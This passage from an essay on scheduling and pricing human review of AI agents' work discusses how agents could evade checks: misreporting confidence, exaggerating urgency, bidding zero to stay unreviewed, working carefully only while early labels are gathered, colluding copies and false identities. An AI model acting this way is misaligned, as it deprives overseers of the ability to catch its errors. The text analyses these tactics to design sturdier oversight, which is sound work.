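Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain and then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implied reward. They found almost no gain over random choice, and each round took about 20 times as long. All the answers came from the model in training, so they probably differed less in quality than answers from 30 models. Selection did protect one small model, Gemma-2B, when it was learning to avoid harmful answers. Its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points on average under two of the judges with random pairs, but hardly changed with selected pairs.

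AI judges supplied the labels in both studies, so neither measured how much human time active selection saves.

### When the agent controls the score

Uncertainty scores can mislead even when no agent is gaming them. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that models from four open families stated higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. In a random pair of one correct answer and one fabrication, the correct answer had the higher confidence only 28% to 36% of the time. An overseer who checked the least confident answers first would have caught fewer fabrications than one who picked at random. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that, on a task about guessing an author's age, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers for five of six leading models.

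A strategic agent doesn't need to distort its score by much. If the overseer ranks by score times loss, C can avoid a check by reporting an error rate just under 5% instead of 10%, which puts its product below B's 150. B can attract a check by reporting 41% instead of 30%, which raises its product to 205, just above A's 200. The overseer loses as much as in the earlier examples of misreporting.

An agent's developer can also train the model to give distorted uncertainty scores. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) describe a lender that trains its model to be "uncertain" about certain applicants so that it can turn them away without openly refusing them. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier to be unsure only about willow trees. Its accuracy stayed at 84% overall and 92% on willows, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the change. A developer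 could use the same method to draw reviewers towards harmless outputs. Rabanser and colleagues also prove that a model's owner can alter confidence on a chosen set of inputs and leave all other outputs unchanged. In principle, the owner could raise confidence to keep outputs away from reviewers, but the experiments only lowered it.

Ye and colleagues' method is harder to manipulate because it estimates difficulty from human labels instead of the agent's reports. An agent could still work carefully until its estimated variance fell and then do worse work. The proof does not cover this case, because the agent's outputs would no longer come from the same distribution.

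### Separate scores and random checks

One defence is to get the score from a model that the agent does not control. For numerical predictions, Zrnic and Candès train a second model on past human labels to predict the size of the first model's errors. Those labels should be separate from the ones used to train the first model, because the first model's errors on its own training data look too small. The agent then can't lower its score just by claiming to be confident. But if its training rewards it for avoiding checks, it may learn to make errors that get low uncertainty scores from the second model.

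Some errors are also hard for any outside model to spot. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a widely used on-device language model and found that its confident errors looked just like its confident correct answers. Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers helped tell them apart. But *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that a model can repeat the same error each time, which makes the error look reliable.

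The overseer can also test the scores against human verdicts. Rabanser and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy on a reference set of labelled inputs. In the willow experiment, the two differed by 58 percentage points in the range they had manipulated. Detection of the manipulation became unreliable as they removed the affected inputs from the reference set. An overseer doesn't know in advance which outputs an agent has mis-scored, so some checks have to go to a random sample of all outputs.

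Random checks also protect the overseer's estimates from bad scores. If an overconfident model gives an output a one-in-a-thousand chance of being checked and a reviewer finds an error in it, that error counts a thousand times and can badly distort the estimate. Li, Zrnic and Candès reduce this danger in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) by mixing the score-based probabilities with equal ones. They use early labels to see how well the scores predict errors, and move closer to equal probabilities when the scores are poor. They prove that, with enough data and a good estimate of the errors, the mixture is at least as precise as either method alone. In tests that included GPT-4o's stated confidence about political bias, politeness and misinformation in texts, the mixture was almost never worse than either method. An agent could still make its scores look better than they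 are by behaving well while the early labels are collected.

Suppose the overseer checks the top-ranked of the four agents and picks the second check at random from the other three. If the scores are honest, C is still checked, and the random check is worth 120 on average, compared with 160 for checking A, so the overseer loses 40 on average. If C is hiding its uncertainty, A is still checked, and the random check is worth 147 on average, compared with 120 for checking B.

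Exposing C this way can take a long time. If C claims an error rate of 1%, reviewers who notice 80% of errors should find about 0.4 errors in 50 checks, but they will find about 4. If C claims just under 5%, they should find about 2 and will still find about 4, a difference that could easily be chance. After 200 checks, they should find about 8 and will find about 16, which is fairly strong evidence against C's claim. If the overseer draws the second check at random in one round out of ten, C will have had 200 random checks after about 6,000 rounds.

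## Several agents waiting for one person

When several agents share one person, answering one makes the others wait longer. The right price for a question therefore depends on which other agents are waiting, and a fixed fee can't reflect that. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Wang et al., 2026) reports, based on usage data from OpenAI's coding platform Codex, that people assign tasks to several agents at once and step in when one needs an answer.

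In one example, two Codex agents stop at the same time. The first is preparing a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone to use for the business day. The second is writing a checkout page and asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

### Two questions in a queue

Suppose each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for the checkout and 1 for the report. The person is free in half of all periods and answers one question each time. Neither agent can do anything useful while it waits. The first answer then arrives after two periods on average, and the second after four.

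| Arrangement | Cost of the checkout's wait | Cost of the report's wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout answered first | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Report answered first | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| A separate person for each agent | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The person should answer the checkout question first. Even then, the total cost is 2 higher than if each task had its own person. Wang and colleagues call this difference the *pairwise price of shared attention*. In a case this simple, it equals the smaller of the two delay costs times the average wait for an answer, which here is 1 × 2.

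Suppose a third agent joins, and its delay costs 2 per period. The best order is then the checkout, the new agent and the report, for a total cost of 22, compared with 14 if each agent had its own person. The checkout question now delays two other tasks by two periods each, at a cost of (2 + 1) × 2 = 6. Before the third agent joined, it delayed only the report, at a cost of 2. The price of the checkout question has tripled because another agent is waiting, although the checkout itself is unchanged.

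### Ranking by a priority number

Answering the question with the highest delay cost first is a special case of a scheduling rule that Wayne Smith published in 1956. When answering times differ, the rule ranks questions by delay cost per minute divided by answering time, from highest to lowest. Suppose one question takes ten minutes to answer and has a delay cost of 4 per minute, while another takes one minute and has a delay cost of 1 per minute. The ratios are 0.4 and 1, so the short question goes first, which gives a total delay cost of 45 instead of 51.

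Robots that share human operators need a more elaborate number, because a robot can often make progress without help. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (2021), Dahiya and colleagues consider a team of operators who supervise a larger fleet of robots, such as those delivering packages in a city. At each point on its route, a robot continues either by itself or under the control of an operator, who can drive only one robot at a time.

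Their method gives each robot a *Whittle index*, which is the charge per minute of operator time at which helping the robot and leaving it alone would have the same total penalty. Suppose each minute of delay adds a penalty of 1, and a robot at a busy crossing needs ten more minutes alone or four with an operator. Leaving it alone gives a penalty of 10, and helping it gives 4 plus the charge for four minutes of operator time, so the index is 1.5. A second robot that needs five minutes alone or three with help has an index of 0.67, so a single operator should help the first robot.

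An index is attractive because a computer can calculate it for each robot separately, however large the fleet. The index makes sense only if raising the charge for help never turns a robot that was better left alone into one worth helping. Dahiya and colleagues give conditions that ensure this for two practical classes of robot behaviour.

### Why no ranking is always right

These scheduling rules do not cover the case of a software agent that lacks information, but may find the answer itself while its question waits and leave the queue.

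In Wang and colleagues' model of several tasks, each agent can search, work or ask, as in their single-agent model, but all the agents share one person, who answers at most one question per period. A central controller decides which waiting question the person answers.

They prove that no priority score can always put the right question first if the controller calculates each task's score from that task alone. Their proof uses a small example with three tasks, which could be purchases of laptops, desks and lamps. A period's delay costs 4 for the laptops, 1 for the desks and 0.5 for the lamps. One search settles whether old records contain the missing requirement, and the chance that they do is 75% for the laptops, 10% for the desks and zero for the lamps. The person is always available, a search costs 0.01, and submitting and answering a question cost 0.05 each. The table gives the lowest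 expected total cost for each choice of first answer.

| Purchases waiting | Laptops first | Desks first | Lamps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops and desks | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| Laptops, desks and lamps | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With two purchases, the person should answer the more urgent laptop question while the desk agent searches. With the lamp purchase added, the person should answer the desk question first and then turn to the lamps, because the laptop agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime. If the person answered the laptop question first, the desk and lamp questions would both still be unanswered 90% of the time. A score based only on the laptop task would not change when the lamp question arrived, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

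Such reversals are rare. Wang and colleagues generated 4,000 random sets of three tasks, again with a person who is always free. In 3,942 of these sets, one of the first two tasks was strictly the better choice for the first answer, both with and without the third task. Among those 3,942 sets, the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% and changed which question the person should answer first in only 0.8%. A good priority score will therefore usually pick the right question. The other agents matter more in the separate problem of deciding which agents should ask at all.

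### Putting a price on each pair

An exact solution takes too long to compute for more than a few tasks, because the number of possible situations multiplies with each one. Wang and colleagues' *Pairwise Coordination Policy* solves only small problems exactly and combines the results:

1. For each task, calculate the lowest expected cost if it had a person to itself.
2. For each pair of tasks, calculate the lowest expected cost if they shared one person, and subtract the two separate costs. The difference is the pair's price.
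3. Estimate the cost of all the unfinished tasks by adding up the separate costs and the prices of all the pairs.
4. In each period, compare the possible plans for who searches, works, asks and gets an answer. Choose the plan with the lowest total of immediate cost and estimated future cost, carry it out, and repeat with whatever the searches and answers have revealed.

The prices matter most for the choice between searching and waiting. Suppose an agent has finished its other work and is waiting for a person who is free in a quarter of all periods. Each period of delay costs 1, an answer costs 0.5, and a search costs 1.5 and succeeds 24% of the time. A successful search saves the answer and an average wait of four periods, or 4.5 in total. The search is therefore worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, less than it costs, so an agent that has the person to itself should wait. If a second agent in the same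 position shares the person, a successful search also shortens that agent's wait by four periods. The search is then worth 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04, more than it costs, so the first agent should search.

The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack their requirement, because the estimate then contains the exact cost of that pair. It is also optimal for any number of tasks when searching is useless and the agents have no other work. It then answers the task with the highest waiting cost first. If searching is useless but the agents have other work, the policy's cost is at most twice the optimum. When a search might still succeed, Wang and colleagues have no general guarantee. They can certify individual cases, but this takes about as much computing as solving them exactly.

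Prices for pairs can also miss a bottleneck that involves three or more tasks. Suppose twelve agents each have nine periods of other work, and the person is always available. Any two agents could get their answers long before they need them, so every pair's price is zero and postponing a question appears to add no cost. But the person can answer only nine of the twelve questions in nine periods. When Wang and colleagues made the policy postpone questions whenever two plans looked equally good, the total cost was 163, while the lowest possible was 114. Their recommended version answers a question in such ties, which makes it optimal in this example.

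### How much the prices save

Wang and colleagues compared the policy with the exact optimum in 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks. They also tried the same policy with every pair's price set to zero, and three simple rules for when to ask.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same policy without pair prices | 1.24% | 21.0% |
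| Ask about everything, costliest wait first | 30.9% | 236% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% |
| Ask about everything, in random order | 58.8% | 331% |

On average, the policy cost 18% less than asking about everything, starting with the costliest wait, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order. Most of that advantage comes from deciding well for each agent separately, since the pair prices reduced the cost by only 1.1%.

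The prices become more useful as the queue grows. In a separate set of simulations, they saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. With 48 tasks, the person answered about five fewer questions, and the policy took 44 milliseconds per decision on a personal computer. An overseer with dozens of agents should probably use the prices, but one with only a few could leave them out and lose little on average.

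The controller also needs a reasonably accurate estimate of how often the person is free. In 144 of the four-task cases, Wang and colleagues set this estimate 20 percentage points too low. The policy's average cost rose to 0.74% above the optimum, and to 10.3% above it in the worst case. The version without prices did slightly better, at 0.53% and 5.8%, because it reacts less strongly when attention seems scarce.

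In a test with language models, agents running on GPT-6.1-Sol worked on four purchasing tasks at a time. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could deliver within a limit the agent had not been told. A search returned six documents, including superseded versions and suppliers' recommendations, but the real limit was among them only if the search succeeded. A script played the person.

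The pair prices made a clear difference only when the person was free in a quarter of the periods and a search cost 1.5. The average cost was then 40.3 with the prices and 46.6 without them, and the agents asked 3.0 questions per set of tasks instead of 4.0. The average saving was 11.2%, but it varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, depending on when the person was free. The theoretical model predicts a saving of 9.4% in this setting, so the result is probably not luck. When the person was always free and a search still cost 1.5, the prices made no difference.

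The agents made no mistakes under any of the policies. They recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 packets that lacked the limit. The test therefore shows that the scheduling works when agents carry out their instructions perfectly. The controller decided when to ask, so the test did not measure how well the agents would make that decision themselves.

### How organisations sort requests now

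Staff at Anthropic already face this problem without such a controller. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a commentary on the company's staff study, quotes an engineer who compares the agents to children. One child announces "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency" with as much alarm as another who has cut a finger. Hochstein argues that the agents can't judge when to interrupt because they don't have a good model of the engineer's goals and current situation. In the terms of the queue example, every agent reports the same delay cost, so the person has to read each request to find out which one matters.

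Wilmers and colleagues describe employees managing the requests by building tools that show what their agents are doing and by monitoring chains of agents. One example Hochstein takes from the study is an agent that triages other agents' requests. Unlike a score for each task, a triage agent can take the whole queue into account. But if every request sounds equally urgent, it has to work out the stakes from the content.

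Managing agents also takes time. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of employees' interactive sessions with Claude devoted to it rose from 10% to 22%. Technical staff can't read everything their agents write. By the study's estimate, reading a week of output from an engineer's or researcher's agents would take 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week.

Hochstein also notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This affects how to interpret the study's finding that agents spend most of their session time waiting for people. If a task isn't due until next week, the company may lose almost nothing when an agent waits overnight for an answer, and the agent's question should have a low priority however long it has been waiting.

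A simpler method, used in customer service, is to change the threshold for escalation when staff are busy. Wang and colleagues give the example of OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company that can adjust its agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight. They cite *Discover OpenTable's secret sauce to building AI agents* (2025), a customer story from Salesforce, which supplies the agents. The story's summary reports that the agent for restaurants resolved cases at a rate 40% better than OpenTable's previous tool. That figure reflects the whole change of tool, so it is weak evidence of the thresholds' effect.

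Lowering the confidence threshold for escalation reduces the number of questions from all agents at once, without anyone having to compare them. Suppose an error is four times as bad as using the person for one check. If a long queue makes each check twice as burdensome, an agent should escalate only when its confidence is below 50%, rather than 75%. The lower threshold doesn't determine which of the remaining questions comes first, and it discourages agents equally, whether their questions would delay nobody or hold up ten others.

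### Agents that jump the queue

The Pairwise Coordination Policy assumes that the controller knows, or can estimate, each task's delay cost and the chance that a search will succeed. If the agents supply those figures, an agent that cares only about its own task can gain by misreporting them. In the example with two questions, the report's agent could claim a delay cost of 5 per period instead of 1. The person would then answer its question first, and its expected wait would fall from four periods to two, reducing its true delay cost by 2. The checkout would wait two periods longer, increasing its delay cost by 8.

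An agent can also move up the queue by claiming that it can't find the answer itself. When the laptop, desk and lamp tasks are all waiting, the best plan is for the laptop agent to search while the person answers the desk question. If the laptop agent is truthful about its urgency but falsely reports that the records are useless, the controller puts its question first, and the person gives it an answer that it probably didn't need. The expected cost of the laptop task falls from about 5.04 to 4.10, but the total for all three tasks rises from 7.36 to 7.65.

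The overseer can prevent some of this by setting the delay costs when assigning the tasks, since it usually knows the deadlines. The chance that a search will succeed is harder to estimate in advance, because the agent may be the only one that has looked at the records. Past search logs could help expose an agent that regularly claims to have no useful records. Another defence is to charge each agent for the delay it causes. The report's agent would then pay 8 to gain 2, so it would have no reason to exaggerate as long as it cared about what it was paying with.

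## Auctions for review slots

Charging the sales report's agent for the delay it causes follows the general principle that an agent that takes up a person's time pays what the other agents lose as a result. An auction applies this principle to review slots. Each agent bids credits, the highest bidders get the slots, and the losing bids set the price.

Suppose for now that a check is worth as much to each agent as it is to the overseer, and that the agents care about their credits. The four agents competing for two slots then value a check at the gross values from the first section: 240 for C, 160 for A, 120 for B and 80 for D.

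### The second-price rule

In a *second-price auction*, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, agents submit sealed bids. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. With a single slot, C wins and pays A's bid of 160, for a gain of 80.

C can't do better by bidding anything other than 240, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. It pays 160 whether it bids 170 or 300, and if it bids 150, it loses a check that it could have had for 80 less than its value. Overbidding doesn't help A either. If A bid 250, it would win the slot but pay 240 for a check worth 160 to it. Whatever the others bid, an agent can't do better than to bid its true value.

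This would not hold if winners paid their own bids. C would then try to guess A's bid and go just above it, and A could win the slot if C guessed too low.

With two slots, C and A win, and both pay the highest losing bid, which is B's 120. If each winner instead paid the next-highest bid, C would pay 160 and A would pay 120. C could then bid 150, come second and get the same check for 120.

The overseer can also set a minimum price. Without one, if only two agents bid for two slots, there is no losing bid to set the price, so the checks are free. A minimum of 20, the cost of the reviewer's time, keeps out agents whose checks are worth less than that, and truthful bidding is still best for everyone else.

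### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism

Some checks take longer than others, and then a single price no longer works. The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism*, or VCG, extends the second-price rule to such cases:

1. Choose the set of checks with the highest total of bids that fits into the available time.
2. For each winner, work out the highest total that the other agents could have had if this winner had not taken part.
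3. Subtract the total that the other agents have now. The winner pays the difference.

In the basic example, the other agents would have had 160 + 120 = 280 without C. With C they have only A's 160, so C pays 120. Without A, the other agents would have had 240 + 120 = 360. With A they have only C's 240, so A also pays 120.

Now suppose that A's work needs both slots and that checking it is worth 300. Checking B and C is worth 360, so they win. Without C, the best use of the time would be to check A for 300. With C, the others get only B's 120, so C pays the difference of 180. Without B, the best use would be to check C and D for 320. With B, the others get C's 240, so B pays 80. C pays more than B for the same amount of time because A would take both slots if C dropped out. If B dropped out, D would take its slot and C would keep the other.

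Truthful bidding is best under VCG for a reason that takes one line of algebra. Let v be the agent's true value for its check, O the total value that the other agents get, and W the total they could have had without it. A winner's net gain is

v − (W − O) = (v + O) − W

The agent's bid does not affect W, so the agent gains most when v + O is as large as possible. If the agent bids v, VCG picks the allocation that maximizes this sum. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) also states that a truthful agent is never worse off than if it had stayed out, and that the allocation is the best one for the group when all agents are truthful.

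The payments also deter the exaggeration that harmed the overseer in the first section. If B bids 250 in the basic example, B and C win. B pays the highest losing bid, A's 160, for a check worth 120, so it loses 40. The overseer also loses 40, because it gets checks worth 360 instead of 400. The two losses are equal because the VCG payment makes B bear the whole loss that its false bid causes.

### Whether language models bid truthfully

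A truthful mechanism helps only if the bidders work out that truthful bidding is best, or at least bid as if they had. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested this with four older models in auctions with three bidders and one item. Each bidder was told its own value, a random amount from $0 to $49. Some auctions used sealed bids under the second-price rule, and others used an ascending clock, where the price rises in steps and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay in. The table gives the average difference between the bid and the true value, in dollars.

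| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models bid too low on average, whereas people in such experiments tend to bid too high. The models mostly reasoned as if the winner paid its own bid. Given a value of $34, GPT-4o wrote "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win" and bid $33.90. On average, GPT-4o bid 82% to 88% of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

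The clock helps because an agent doesn't have to reason about what the others might bid. While the price is below what a slot is worth to the agent, leaving gives up any chance of a gain. Staying in can't hurt, since the agent can still leave later. With two review slots, D would leave at 80 and B at 120, and C and A would then win at 120, as they would with sealed bids.

A better explanation of the rules also helps. When Zhu and colleagues told the models that the bid determines whether they win but not what they pay, the average size of the error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining what happens after a winning and a losing bid reduced it to $1.29. Prompting the models to think about the other bidders raised it from $3.16 to $3.93, so an overseer should probably explain the payment rule without mentioning rivals. Newer models need less help, and Zhu and colleagues describe a panel of more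 capable ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, as already bidding almost truthfully.

Underbidding doesn't harm the overseer if every agent does it to the same degree, because the order of the bids stays the same. It matters when the agents run on different models, which may underbid to different degrees. If the other agents bid truthfully, A loses its slot to B once A bids more than 25% below its value.

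The models in the experiment knew their values exactly, but an agent bidding for a check has to estimate its own error rate, which is the harder part of the problem. If C believes its error rate is 4% when it is actually 10%, it bids 96 and loses to both A and B. VCG doesn't prevent this, because it only gives C a reason to report its belief, whether or not that belief is accurate.

### Agents that do not want to be checked

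Everything so far depends on a check being worth as much to the agent as to the overseer. Suppose instead that B doesn't value credits, perhaps because its training never rewarded it for saving them. B can then bid 250, or a million, and the price of 160 won't deter it. B takes A's slot, just as it did without payments.

Or suppose that A gains from staying unchecked. It bids nothing, C and B win at a price of 80, and A's output, with 10,000 at stake, goes out unchecked. A's bid of zero is still truthful, because a check is worth less than nothing to A. A truthful mechanism gets agents to reveal what they want, even when they want to avoid review.

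How far an agent's bid departs from the overseer's value depends on what the agent stands to lose. Let s be the share of the loss L that the agent bears if an error gets through, and g whatever else a check would take from it, such as the reward for a shortcut that a reviewer would forbid. Its truthful bid is then

s × p × d × L − g

or zero if this is negative. If s is the same for every agent and g is zero, the bids put the checks in the right order. If the other agents bear their full losses and A bears less than 75% of its own, A falls behind B. Even if A bears its full loss, it falls behind B once g is above 40. An agent with a fairly small secret can therefore drop out of an auction that it ought to win.

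The main limit on auctions for human review is that the slots go to the agents that bid the most. Those are the agents that most need checking only if each agent is penalized for its own errors in proportion to the damage and has nothing else to lose from being reviewed.

Online advertising has a similar problem. In *Audited Auctions*, Parker, Maayan and colleagues (2026) point out that a VCG auction can select an arbitrarily harmful advertisement, because bids reflect what the space is worth to advertisers but not the ad's effect on everyone else. In their example, one advertiser values the space at 2 and does 3 units of harm to the public, while another values it at 1 and does 1 unit of good. The harmful advertiser wins, for a net value of −1, although the other would have produced a net value of 2.

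The auction provably picks the best advertisers if each winner pays an expected penalty equal to the harm it does, or receives a reward equal to the good. For example, if an advertiser values a slot at 2 but would do 3 in harm, the penalty lowers its value to −1, so it stays away. If another values the slot at 1 and would do 1 in good, the reward raises its value to 2. The auctioneer can investigate only one winner in ten and keep the expected penalty the same by multiplying the penalty by ten.

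The penalties are much less useful when investigators make mistakes. Suppose they investigate one winner in ten and penalise 50% of the harmful advertisers they investigate, but also 40% of the beneficial ones. A harmful advertiser then faces a 5% chance of a penalty, and only a penalty above 40 keeps it out. A beneficial one faces a 4% chance but values the space at only 1, so any penalty above 25 drives it away. Any penalty large enough to keep out the harmful advertiser therefore also drives away the beneficial one.

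An overseer who copied this scheme would have to change who pays, because in advertising the winner does the harm, while in an auction for checks the harm comes from agents that didn't buy one. The overseer would have to charge A for errors in unreviewed work, either when the damage is discovered or after an audit that A didn't request. If half of these errors are discovered, the charge must be 2 × L for A's expected loss to equal the overseer's.

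Even then, an agent is penalized only for errors that somebody notices. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) deals with this problem in an auction where sellers of AI models compete to answer a query and are paid according to the score an evaluator later gives the answer. A seller bases its bid on the score it expects, including the effect of the evaluator's mistakes, because the answer's true quality doesn't affect what it earns. An agent that bids for review would likewise pay to remove the errors likely to be noticed and let the others through.

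### Robots that bid for an operator

The closest working precedent comes from robotics. In *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024), several robots bid for the help of one person who can take over any of them by remote control. At each step, every robot estimates how much its expected total future reward would increase if the person performed its next action instead of the robot, and bids that amount. The person helps the robot with the highest positive bid, and the others act by themselves.

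The robots treat the operator's skill as an unknown number θ between 0 and 1, and each task's chance of success depends on it. In one experiment, for example, the operator succeeds at some tasks with probability 0.1 + 0.9θ and at others with probability 0.05 + 0.8θ. The robots share one estimate of θ and update it each time they see the operator succeed or fail.

A single observation can change the estimate a good deal. If all values of θ are equally likely at first, the operator has a 45% chance of success at a task of the 0.05 + 0.8θ type. After the operator helps one robot with a task of the 0.1 + 0.9θ type, that chance rises to 56% if the help succeeded and falls to 32% if it failed. Another robot that succeeds 40% of the time by itself should therefore ask for help after the success but not after the failure.

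A robot that plans only for itself ignores this benefit, so Costen and colleagues add a bonus to the bid for actions that are likely to make the estimate of θ more certain. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets how much the bonus counts. With two robots and ten tasks each, bidding did about as well as planning for both robots jointly when α was between 0.4 and 0.6. Bidding did worse when α was very low, because the robots learned too little about the operator, and when it was very high, because they put gathering information ahead of their tasks. The bidding system took 2 minutes per decision, while the joint planner took 10.5 minutes with two robots and about 193 minutes with three.

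The second experiment simulated four robots crossing a city. The bidding system's average reward was −132, compared with −200 for the Whittle index method of Dahiya and colleagues. (The rewards are negative because every move carries a penalty.) Bidding also did better on a more general map with two to eight robots. Part of the advantage comes from the test, which hid the operator's true skill from the Whittle index method, even though that method assumes the skill is known.

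The robots work as a team, report their estimates honestly rather than strategically, and pay nothing when they win. A robot that cared only about its own route could claim a huge benefit at every step and keep the operator to itself. Second-price payments would remove the reason to exaggerate, but they would probably also remove the bonus from the bids, since a selfish robot has no reason to pay for information that mostly helps others. The operators were also simulated, and their skill stayed constant during each run, whereas a human reviewer's skill can change with fatigue.

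The shared estimate of the reviewer's skill is the most useful part for an overseer. If the reviewer's detection rate d turns out to be 0.4 instead of 0.8 for one kind of work, every bid for that kind of work should fall by half. The overseer could keep this estimate itself so that the agents could not distort it.

### Budgets

The simplest way to make credits scarce is to give each agent a fixed allowance. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes this for AI assistants that compete for shared resources on behalf of their users. Every user gets the same amount of a virtual currency, so richer users can't use their wealth to outbid the rest. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, as does the paper's test of fairness, the *envy test*. An allocation passes if no user would prefer another user's resources and leftover currency to their own.

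Equal allowances make sense when the agents represent different people with equal claims on a shared service, such as customers of a company that sells expert review. They make less sense for one overseer who wants to prevent the largest losses. If each of the four agents has 100 credits to spend, C, A and B all bid 100, and the overseer can't tell from their bids which checks matter most. If the overseer picks two of the three at random, those checks are worth 347 on average, instead of 400. Setting allowances in proportion to the stakes would avoid this, but the overseer would then have to estimate the stakes, which is part of what the auction was supposed to reveal.

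Budgets also undermine truthful bidding over several rounds, as *Inference Auctions* showed for computing time. Suppose C has 600 credits for ten rounds and the price is always 120. A check is worth 240 to C in each of the first five rounds and 1,000 in each of the last five. If C bids truthfully, it wins the first five checks, worth 1,200 in total, and has no credits left. If it divides every value by 2.5 before bidding, it bids 96 and loses in the first five rounds, then bids 400 and wins the last five checks, worth 5,000 in total. The bidding software in *Inference Auctions* makes this kind of adjustment without forecasting demand or rival bids.

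The division makes sense for C but confuses the overseer. C's bid of 96 for a check worth 240 ranks below B's bid of 120, although the overseer would gain more from checking C in all ten rounds. If all agents divided by the same number, the ranking would stay the same, but an agent with a tight budget divides by more than an agent with credits to spare.

The way the overseer refills credits also affects how agents bid. If unspent credits never expire, an agent can hoard them through quiet weeks and then buy every slot on a busy day. Agents whose credits expire at midnight will spend what they have left even on checks of little value. Suppose D has 200 credits left in the evening and bids them all for a check worth 80. It takes A's slot, and the overseer gets checks worth 320 in total instead of 400. Tomašev and colleagues suggest releasing credits at regular intervals so that the market follows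 changing priorities, and they cite research on local currencies that recommends keeping money in circulation to prevent hoarding. Letting agents carry over part of their unspent credits would presumably reduce both problems.

Skill is another source of inequality. Tomašev and colleagues warn that more capable agents may bid more effectively, which would defeat the purpose of equal allowances. Skill matters little in a single VCG auction, since an agent's best strategy is to bid what the check is worth to it. But when agents must spread a budget over many rounds, a better planner gets more checks for the same credits, whether or not its work needs them more.

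### Auctions that repeat

An agent that loses today can often bid again tomorrow, which changes what it should bid even if it has plenty of credits. Suppose B values a slot at 120, expects tomorrow's price to be 60, and loses 10 by waiting a day. Its expected gain from waiting is 120 − 60 − 10 = 50, so it should pay no more than 120 − 50 = 70 today. If it bid its full value of 120, it could win at a price of 100 and gain only 20.

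The overseer has no reason to mind this, because B's low bid moves B's check to a quieter day and leaves today's slot to an agent that can't wait. But the bid now depends on B's forecast of future prices, so the overseer can no longer read p × d × L directly from it.

Repetition is more worrying if the overseer learns from the results, for example by using reviewers' verdicts to decide which agents to watch more closely. A check that exposes C's errors today then leads to more checks of C later, so C has a reason to bid less now if it wants to avoid them. In the formula above, the verdict's effect on future scrutiny adds to g.

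### Collusion and false identities

VCG protects the overseer only if the agents act separately. In the basic example, C and A could persuade B to bid zero. D's 80 would then become the highest losing bid, and the two winners would save 40 each, which they could share with B in later rounds. The overseer would still get the right checks, but the price would no longer reflect how scarce they are. If D also bid zero, the checks would be free, apart from any minimum price.

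Collusion does more damage when checks differ in length. Suppose C is absent, and A's work needs both slots and is worth 300. B and D together are worth only 200, so A should win. But if B and D each bid 300, their total is 600 and they take both slots. Under VCG, B's price is the difference between what the other agents could have had without B and what they have with B. Without B they could have had 300, from either A or D. With B they still have D's 300, so B pays nothing, and by the same calculation neither does D. The overseer loses 100 because B and D won instead of A.

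Neither agent could do this alone. If B alone had raised its bid to 300, B and D would still have won, but B would have paid 220 for a check worth 120. Each needs to rely on the other, which may be easier for copies of one language model than for human bidders. Copies given similar prompts tend to reason alike, so each could predict the other's bid without communicating. They might also share a blind spot, or a reluctance to let reviewers see a certain kind of work, and so fail to bid for checks that would catch the same errors, even without any agreement. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility in an auction for human review.

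A single owner can get the same result without a partner by bidding under several names, for example by registering one agent as both B and D. If all checks take the same time and the agent wants only one, extra names don't lower the price, because an additional bid can only raise it or win a slot the agent doesn't need. Extra names do increase the agent's allowance, so if a scheme gives each name 100 credits, an agent that registers ten times has 1,000.

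Computer scientists call this a *Sybil attack*. Tomašev and colleagues propose to prevent it by requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, for example through an iris scan or a network of people who vouch for one another. Inside one organisation, the overseer usually knows who started each agent, so a simpler defence is to give the allowance to the person or project and let any number of agents draw on it.

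The overseer can limit collusion by setting the minimum price close to the usual price. In the basic example, with a minimum of 100, C and A would save at most 20 each by silencing B and D. But on a quiet day, a high minimum would leave a slot empty that D could have used.

### Bonds for attention

An auction requires agents to pay for a check whether or not it proves useful. Parker and colleagues mention earlier work on spam that included a proposal to make payment depend on the reader's verdict. Under an *attention bond*, an unknown sender puts up a small sum with each email. The recipient reads the message, then returns the money or keeps it if the message wasted their time. A friend risks almost nothing by writing, while someone who sends a million advertisements could lose a million bonds.

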